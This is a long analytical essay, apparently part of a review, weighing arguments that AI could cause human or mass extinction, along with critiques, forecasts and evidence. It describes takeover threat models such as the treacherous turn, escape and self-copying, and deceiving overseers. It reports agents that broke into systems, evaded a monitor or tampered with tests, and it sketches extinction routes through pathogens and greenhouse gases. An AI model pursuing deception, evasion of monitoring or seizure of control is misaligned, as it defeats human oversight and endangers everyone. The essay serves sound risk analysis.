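The argument that AI could directly cause extinction requires only AI that is better than people at the particular things that would let it take over, and may not require even that. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, allows that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. The argument therefore doesn't depend on "superintelligence" having a clear meaning, which some sceptics doubt it has. In a 2023 *Noema* essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that there are many forms of intelligence and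 that success on a set of tasks doesn't capture them all.

### Goals that nobody intended

A very capable AI would be harmless if it reliably did what people wanted. Bostrom gives two reasons why it might not. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind. He also argues that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and their own survival. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

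Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody writes down a modern AI's goals. Developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well, and more than one goal can produce the same scores. Suppose developers reward a system whenever its code passes a set of tests. It might learn to write good code, or to get the tests to pass by any available means. The two look identical until the system has a chance to tamper with the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, but they now buy sweeteners that provide none.

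*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "misalignment" to mean AI pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever its developers intended. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that fear of such AI projects human nature onto machines. In their view, people want power and survival because they evolved in competition with one another, and a machine that did not evolve would have these drives only if someone built them in.

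Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off, despite having no survival instinct, is a reply to this. But a robot with a modest task might gain very little by resisting, and developers can train systems to accept correction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that an AI could do great harm without malice, but say this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

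Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more technical objection in 2024. Some people argue that AI is likely to be misaligned because many possible goals would lead to high scores in training, so a system is unlikely to learn the intended one. Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning would predict that AI fails on almost every new example, because countless settings of its internal numbers fit the training data but fail elsewhere. In practice, trained systems usually handle new examples well.

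This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on counting alone. But good behaviour on ordinary new examples is limited evidence of how a system would behave if it really could overpower the people supervising it, which is the dangerous case and one that training can't safely include. Current systems also sometimes behave badly. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had coordinated without permission and broken into another company's systems during a security test, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. It is therefore easy to believe that some future AI will do things its makers forbade. It is much less certain that it would hold a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival.

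### Why people might fail to stop it

Bostrom argues that people can't count on switching off a dangerous AI, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. While weak, an AI with unintended goals would do best to cooperate, because its makers would correct it if it misbehaved. It would change its behaviour only when it was strong enough to win. By then it might have copied itself onto many computers, made money and recruited people who didn't know what they were working for. In an illustrative story by Yudkowsky and Soares, an escaped AI releases an engineered disease, and people then depend on AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers.

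*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, argues that taking control requires surprisingly little killing. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. But the Dutch were also facing an army that had already overrun much of their country. The example shows that a superior force can win without killing most of its opponents, but it doesn't show how an AI would acquire such a force.

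Richards and colleagues expect AI to preserve humanity rather than destroy it, because AI needs people to mine metals, make chips, build power stations and lay cables. It could do without people only if the whole chain from mines to data centres ran automatically. They argue that this would take a long time to achieve because robots improve more slowly than software, and that each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

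This argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden massacre by an AI that exists only in data centres, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control. An AI could gain power while people still did the physical work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate that work themselves. A chance to intervene also helps only if somebody notices the problem and acts. When METR tested the system that OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its own agents, it found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

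People could also stop earlier, before anyone builds a system too capable to contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal is about how each could check that the other was complying. Training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than research ideas. The third premise therefore depends partly on politics. It could be false because people choose not to build a superintelligence, even if one would be impossible to stop once it existed.

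### From losing control to dying out

An AI catastrophe would not necessarily lead to extinction, though people often assume it would. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when AI researchers give their odds of "doom", some mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Acharya, Krueger, Russell and colleagues (2023) warn of an "irreversible loss of human control", which is different from everyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people are widely scattered and some could adapt even after a terrible disaster.

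Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill people mostly out of indifference, because it would take land, energy and materials that people also need. They add that it might also act to prevent people from building a rival AI.

One objection is that an AI able to collect the Sun's light would lose almost nothing by sparing humanity, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a misaligned AI might care about people a tiny amount, and that this could be enough for it to spare them. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an AI would still need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. The Earth's share of sunlight is equivalent to about $77 of a $170 billion fortune, and billionaires don't give $77 to everyone who asks.

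That reply works against the claim that an AI would spare humanity simply because doing so would take few resources, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing and rewarded for being helpful would have no concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that an AI with slight concern for people might satisfy it in a way that no person would choose. Nobody has evidence that could settle what a superintelligence would value, so this is the most speculative of the four premises.

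### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis with three scenarios.

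| Scenario | What AI would have to do | RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Deceive leaders or gain control of weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Design, make and spread them, then reach the survivors | Can't rule out extinction |
| Geoengineering | Organise the secret manufacture of very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

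The team concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the warheads would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the Cretaceous. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.

A pathogen would have to be extraordinarily lethal to cause human extinction by itself. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 out of 8.2 billion, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. Reaching communities that had cut themselves off would be harder, and would take follow-up attacks by robots or by people working for the AI.

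Geoengineering with carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could retreat towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries or longer. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere habitable.

The need for secrecy would be a serious obstacle. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned industrial gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. The amount in RAND's scenario is more than 20,000 times larger. An AI would have to store nearly all of it without leaks, corrupt the measurements, or already be so powerful that detection didn't matter.

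In all three scenarios, RAND concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it are dead.

Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, but that causing extinction would be very hard. The study itself is somewhat less reassuring. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls the geoengineering scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team also says that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors gathered, and that a small remaining population could die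 in a later natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND had no reason to limit a superintelligence to three methods. The objection is fair, because an AI better than people at science might find a fourth. But an argument that relies on methods nobody can describe is impossible to check, and some readers of the Observatory's reply complained that it had no concrete example.

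The Observatory's other, stronger objection is that RAND mostly considers an AI trying to exterminate people who are still free to resist. An AI that had already taken control could kill them by any method and at any speed, with no need for secrecy. That would make extinction much easier to carry out, but the argument would then depend mostly on the third premise, and it would still be unclear why the AI would want to kill everyone.

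RAND's first requirement, that the AI have the goal of causing extinction, also depends on the scenarios RAND chose. An AI that released a pathogen and hunted down the survivors would clearly be trying to kill everyone, but one that expanded its industry until the Earth was too hot to live on would only need to be indifferent to the result.

### Whether other species would die too

Even if all four premises are true, they imply only human extinction. The case for a mass extinction needs a fifth premise, that whatever killed people would also eliminate about three quarters of all species. Whether that is true depends on how people were killed.

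A pathogen that infected only humans, and perhaps a few close relatives such as chimpanzees, would fall far short of causing a mass extinction. If humans died out, some other species would follow, including parasites that live only on people and rare species that survive because conservationists protect them.

If an AI also started a major nuclear war, more species would go extinct. Kaiho's highest forecast for such a war is 51%, well below the 75% threshold.

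Heat severe enough to kill every last person would probably kill most large land animals and many plants first, because people can cool buildings, grow food indoors and move to the poles, and very few other species can do any of this. The heating would also arrive much faster than the warming at the end of the Permian. Microbes and some deep-sea life might survive, but RAND's geoengineering scenario could well cause a mass extinction as well as human extinction.

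The industrial route needs no special gases, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. If AI-run industry used a thousand times as much, from nuclear reactors for example, the extra heat would be 40 watts per square metre. At 0.8°C for each watt, the value that matches the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, this gives

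0.04 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 32°C

of eventual warming. The true figure could be quite different, since that value comes from much smaller changes, but heating on anything like this scale would be far beyond the warming in any of the Big Five. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would take about 73 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every year, it would take ten.

This calculation shows only that such heating is physically possible. An AI might do most of its work in space, radiate its heat there, or have no use for so much energy. It might also keep wild ecosystems because it found them interesting or useful.

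One loose precedent is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which, according to Richards and colleagues, may have changed the atmosphere and helped to cause a mass extinction. They use the example to show that a species doesn't have to be more intelligent than others to drive them extinct. The example also shows that a species can do this without intending to. But land plants had millions of years to spread, and nobody knows whether an AI would alter the planet at all.

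Very little research addresses whether AI could directly cause a mass extinction of species. RAND considered only the survival of humans, and Sienicki and Sienicki analyse only human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. The claim that AI could cause a mass extinction therefore rests on a few inferences from physics and from the goals a superintelligence might have. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence that AI could kill all humans, which is itself speculative.

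### How soon it could happen

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the first premise could come true almost immediately. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

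The forecast is not independent evidence, because its biggest single source was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From that assessment, the forecasters estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

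The group's original scenario, published in April 2025, had superintelligence arriving in 2027. By the end of 2025 it had pushed the date back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and less than a year later its forecasts were close to 2027 again. Swings this large suggest that any single date deserves little confidence, although it is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives.

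Others who take the danger seriously are more cautious about the timing. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects AI to surpass people in all areas in about five years.

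Even if AI capable of causing extinction did not arrive until 2040, that would be only 14 years away. If it killed everyone soon after arriving, it would be closer to a transition risk than to a danger that builds up over decades, as warming and habitat loss do. Gradual disempowerment would be slower.

Two possibilities could stretch it out. An AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, so extinction could come centuries after people lost the power to prevent it. Or people might survive the first superhuman systems and go on building new ones, each with some chance of escaping control. If that chance of extinction were 0.5% a year, the risk over a century would be

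1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence could become powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising. If it were also safe, it could end this recurring risk. If no system ever gained such a lead, people would have to keep every new system they built under control.

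## AI as a slow driver that works through institutions and other hazards

Advanced AI might raise extinction risk even if no system ever tried to seize control. Researchers have made three separate claims of this kind.

- Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many lesser harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse.
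- Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence because the economy, culture and the state no longer need them, even if nothing visibly breaks down.
- Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even today's AI could be a risk factor, because it could make war and other familiar dangers worse.

Claims that AI raises extinction risk slowly, through institutions and other hazards, describe a collapse, a loss of power, or a deadlier version of some other disaster. In each case, something more would have to happen for everyone to die.

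### Small harms that weaken society before a shock

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure.

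Society could survive any one of these problems. In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people can't work together to restore order because they no longer trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story has the same structure as Lawrence's model of stresses and triggers. AI supplies most of the stresses, and they make an ordinary shock more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a severe grid failure is 10% per decade, and that 1% of such failures would lead to a global collapse. Over five decades, the risk of collapse is about

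5 × 10% × 1% = 0.5%

If the harms from AI double the chance that a grid failure leads to collapse in each decade after the first, the risk becomes about

10% × (1% + 2% + 4% + 8% + 16%) = 3.1%

That is six times as high, although the grid fails no more often than before.

It is much harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. Like Liu and colleagues, Kasirzadeh argues that a collapse today could spread worldwide, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That disruption is good evidence that a crisis can become global, but not that recovery would be impossible. World output was back above its pre-pandemic level by 2021.

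Nothing in the story would kill everyone. Kasirzadeh mentions AI-designed pathogens among the background dangers, but they play no part in the final sequence. If the collapse were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but human extinction would need a further cause, such as a pathogen released during the wars.

Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses the accumulative hypothesis to criticise a model of AI risk by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They set out the ways humanity might survive AI, one of which is that AI never becomes extremely powerful. That would rule out a takeover, but weaker systems could still do the kind of damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

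Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would be too much. She proposes that separate bodies monitor AI's effects in different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Such monitoring would be useful even if no collapse turned out to be permanent.

### Losing influence in the economy, culture and the state

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work to function, which gives them a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

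Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI worked better and more cheaply than people, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, and much less money would go to workers. The change could speed itself up, since students and employers have little reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace.

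Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

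Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who depended on skilled workers and large armies had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. Taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect, and automated security forces would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

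The example of oil also shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still taxes its workers and depends on them to run the country, so its case doesn't show what would happen if a government hardly needed its people.

### How one loss weakens the remedy for another

People might hope to use one institution to repair another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can move the problem instead of solving it.

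| Problem | Obvious remedy | How the remedy could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their wages | The state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income | Citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes |
| AI spreads harmful ideas | The state regulates what people see and hear | Officials gain more control over what citizens know about them |
| The government ignores its citizens | Voters get more direct power | AI-generated propaganda has more influence on policy |

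Companies can also use their wealth to block reform. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and public opinion, and it had to pay people to do that work. AI could make such campaigns cheaper and better at finding weak points.

This can happen without any AI planning it. A manager hands decisions to AI to cut costs, a minister does so to keep up with a rival country, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion. Each choice may be sensible, and every system may do exactly what its user asked.

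These arguments show only that a remedy could backfire. A government could pay everyone an income and also strengthen the courts and protect the right to vote. The danger is greatest if people seek those protections only after they have lost their economic power, because they would then have less leverage to win them.

### Whether lost power would end in death

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs.

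The first could turn into the second because some resources are limited. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 1%. Their total income is still ten times what it was. But land has not grown, and if people could buy only 1% of it, they would have far less than they use today. Farming alone takes up more than a third of the world's land.

This example assumes that AI-run businesses would want most of the land and that governments would let them buy it. People could also grow food on much less land if energy were cheap. Even so, the example shows that rising average income would not guarantee that people could afford to eat.

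Extinction would go further, since even people who own land or shares in AI companies would have to die. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital won't keep people in power, which uses the example of England's landed aristocrats losing power to industrialists. But the aristocrats didn't starve, and some of their descendants still own large estates, so the comparison is evidence only that an elite can lose power.

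Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction is plausible because the loss of power would be global and permanent, while keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. They also quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually hand over control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Automated industries would come to supply one another with everything they needed, and people would die from pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination. He thought the last survivors would most likely die between 2040 and 2050, so the process he describes as gradual could take less than a generation.

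Critch's scenario has a clearer cause of death than most accounts of disempowerment. Its weak point is the assumption that nobody would stop the industries while they were visibly making the Earth uninhabitable. People might by then be unable to stop them, but they would have to have lost much more power than a low share of income implies.

If AI-run industry took over most of the remaining forests and grasslands, it could cause a mass extinction even while people survived. Conservation depends on people who care about wild species and have enough power to protect them. This is only an inference, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate species losses.

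### Early evidence on persuasion and jobs

Some premises can be checked now. Kasirzadeh's story depends on AI's ability to manipulate public opinion, and experiments show that AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, the effects had shrunk to 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for the human experts.

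A chatbot in daily use may have much less influence than one in an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

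Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a political debate.

A small effect could still matter if it kept growing. If opinion moved by 1 point every eight weeks and none of the change faded, the total would be 6.5 points after a year. But only about a seventh of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured was still there when they checked again. If the same share survived from one eight-week period to the next, the total would level off at

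1 / (1 − 1/7) ≈ 1.2 points

Nobody has measured covert persuasion over several years, so the true pattern is unknown. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it.

These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots are already transforming public opinion unnoticed. They are less relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' cultural argument, which is mainly about AI producing and selecting most of what people read, watch and hear.

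The evidence on jobs is mixed too. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, software or data, which are still growing and where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money.

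By contrast, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes continued growth in Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports rapid growth in overseas call centres. Both could be compatible with a worldwide decline, because the Philippine figure includes other kinds of work and companies may be moving jobs there from richer countries.

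A fall of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year. At that pace, the number of jobs would take more than 30 years to halve, though the decline is getting faster. The figure also covers only one occupation, and chatbots may not be the sole cause. Gradual disempowerment would require people to lose their economic value in nearly every occupation.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation. If the model is right, good wages today are little reassurance, and the theory is hard to test before it is too late. The share of major business decisions that AI makes, which they suggest tracking alongside wages, might be a better early warning.

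### AI and biological weapons

AI could be a risk factor without causing mass unemployment or social collapse, and whether the result is extinction depends on which hazard AI makes worse.

Biological weapons are probably the most important example, because an engineered pathogen is one of the few weapons that might reach nearly everyone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could help beginners with practical laboratory work. They gave 153 novices tasks that resembled steps in making a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

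Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

The result is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists, but models have improved a great deal since then. The trial also can't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who already have the practical skills beginners lack and are more likely to be able to make a dangerous pathogen.

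### Nuclear war and emissions

AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that some of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. AI that combined images and signals from many sensors might find submarines or mobile launchers that were previously safe. In a 2018 RAND report, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn pointed out that such AI might be dangerous even if it didn't work. A government that believed its missiles were exposed might launch them sooner in a crisis.

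Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a broader danger, an "AI cold war" in which countries that fear falling behind might neglect safety, build autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other threats. This could make war between them more likely, even if AI played no part in the fighting.

These links differ in how much they could add to extinction risk. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, roughly a thirtieth of his figure for engineered pandemics. If his estimates are about right and AI raised both risks by the same percentage, it would add about 30 times as much risk through pandemics as through nuclear war. This helps explain why many researchers worry more about biological risks.

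Emissions from data centres are a much weaker link between AI and mass extinction risk. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that generating electricity for all data centres, including those not used for AI, released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It projected 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew especially fast. The higher figure is still less than 1.5% of emissions from the world's energy system.

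The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming. Emissions of 500 million tonnes a year for 50 years would therefore add

0.5 billion × 50 / 1,000 billion × 0.45°C ≈ 0.01°C

The projection may prove too low, but even ten times the projected amount would add only about 0.1°C. That would do some harm to people and other species, but it wouldn't make warming a plausible cause of human extinction. AI could affect the climate much more by changing how fast the rest of the economy grows and what energy it uses.

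### Competition between developers

Competition could drive both disempowerment and the misuse of AI. Grey and Segerie call competition a "risk amplifier", along with accidents, corporate indifference, unpredictability and the failure to cooperate. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) write in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that institutions have survived their own contradictions partly because people act slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes. AI could remove that time by making everything happen faster.

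Competition can change an industry even if most managers are cautious. Suppose firms that let AI make most of their decisions produce 10% of an industry's output and grow 10% a year faster than the others. They will produce half the output after

ln(9) / ln(1.1) ≈ 23 years

and 90% after about 46 years. The managers of the other firms never change their minds. Their firms just become less important.

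A rule that every firm had to follow could prevent this, but a rule in one country might only move the business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the world's strongest economies could then be the ones where people have the least power.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules for American AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

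If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and slow progress by a third. Progress would slow less if the company could do other useful work during the wait. The wait would give evaluators time to find dangerous behaviour, and a common rule would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones in the same country.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. Amodei has a commercial interest, and expensive tests could make it harder for new companies to compete. These concerns are a reason to have someone independent design the rules, but they don't make competing companies more likely to slow down on their own.

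Pacing AI development is mainly a remedy for sudden loss of control. It would do little to stop ordinary businesses and governments from handing more decisions to the AI they already have, though it could give them more time to adapt before the next model is released.

### Resistance and the limits of gradual scenarios

People may resist disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they treat people as onlookers and leave out the protests, strikes and political movements that new technology often provokes.

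His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly, and the United States has left developers much freer. Disempowerment might go far in some countries and stall in others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be global.

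Jedlička adds that expectations can change events before the technology arrives. If enough people believe that superhuman AI is close, they may force governments to restrict it, which would help make the prediction false. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions resistance to surveillance, although in her account this resistance leads governments to increase surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but they expect AI-equipped police to predict and suppress it.

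Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The Luddites failed to stop the machines. Later generations of factory workers did win better conditions, but one of their main methods was the strike, which works only if employers need workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will remove that need, past victories are a poor guide to what will happen once it does, though they are a better guide to the next few years, while most employers still depend on people.

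Resistance could also create other dangers. Jedlička expects some conflicts over AI to turn violent, within countries or between them. A revolt might keep people in power but start a war. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the people it was meant to overthrow.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give another reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

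They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, for example, the blackout would be much less likely to lead to riots and war if engineers could restart the power grid within hours of the cyberattack.

Institutional reform is a less complete answer to gradual disempowerment, because AI might weaken the institutions that need it. Slow adoption gives people time to act, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Kulveit and colleagues suggest practical steps such as limits on AI ownership of assets, faster democratic processes, and AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests in negotiations too quick or complex for them to follow. They consider limits on AI's influence mostly a stopgap, since the more profit companies lose to a limit, the harder they will try to get around it.

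### How AI could reduce other risks

The same abilities that make AI dangerous could help people prevent disasters. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this but don't settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks. AI could help scientists design vaccines, spot outbreaks in wastewater, find software flaws before criminals do, or check whether countries are keeping to a treaty.

AI might also cut far more emissions than it causes. The International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, nearly three times its highest projection for emissions from data centres. But the agency saw no sign that companies would adopt the tools widely enough, and if energy services became cheaper, people might use more of them.

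AI could also help deflect asteroids, but the benefit would be small. Natural hazards pose an extinction risk of at most about 0.1% per century, so even perfect protection against them couldn't offset a 1% risk from AI. Most of the possible benefit would have to come from reducing human-made dangers.

For engineered pandemics, much depends on whether the defences arrive in time. Suppose AI doubles the chance of a serious attack but eventually makes each attack only a third as likely to cause a global catastrophe. Once both changes have happened, the annual risk is two thirds of what it was. But suppose the defences arrive ten years after the weapons. If the original annual risk is 1 unit, the total over 30 years is

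(10 × 2) + (20 × 2/3) ≈ 33 units

Without AI, the total would have been 30 units. Over those 30 years, the delay adds more risk than AI removes, even though AI makes every later year safer. If the defences took only five years, the total would be about 27 units, and AI would have reduced the risk.

It is quite possible that defences will lag behind dangerous biological tools. A company can release a new biological design tool in a day, while testing a vaccine can take months and improving ventilation in schools, offices and hospitals can take decades. Governments could shorten the delay by paying for defences before the most dangerous tools become widely available.

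## How experts rank AI among extinction risks

Most people who have estimated extinction risks numerically rank AI at or near the top. Their estimates for AI range from about 0.1% to 70%, but they cover different outcomes over different periods, and many come from people who were already worried about AI.

### The newest estimates

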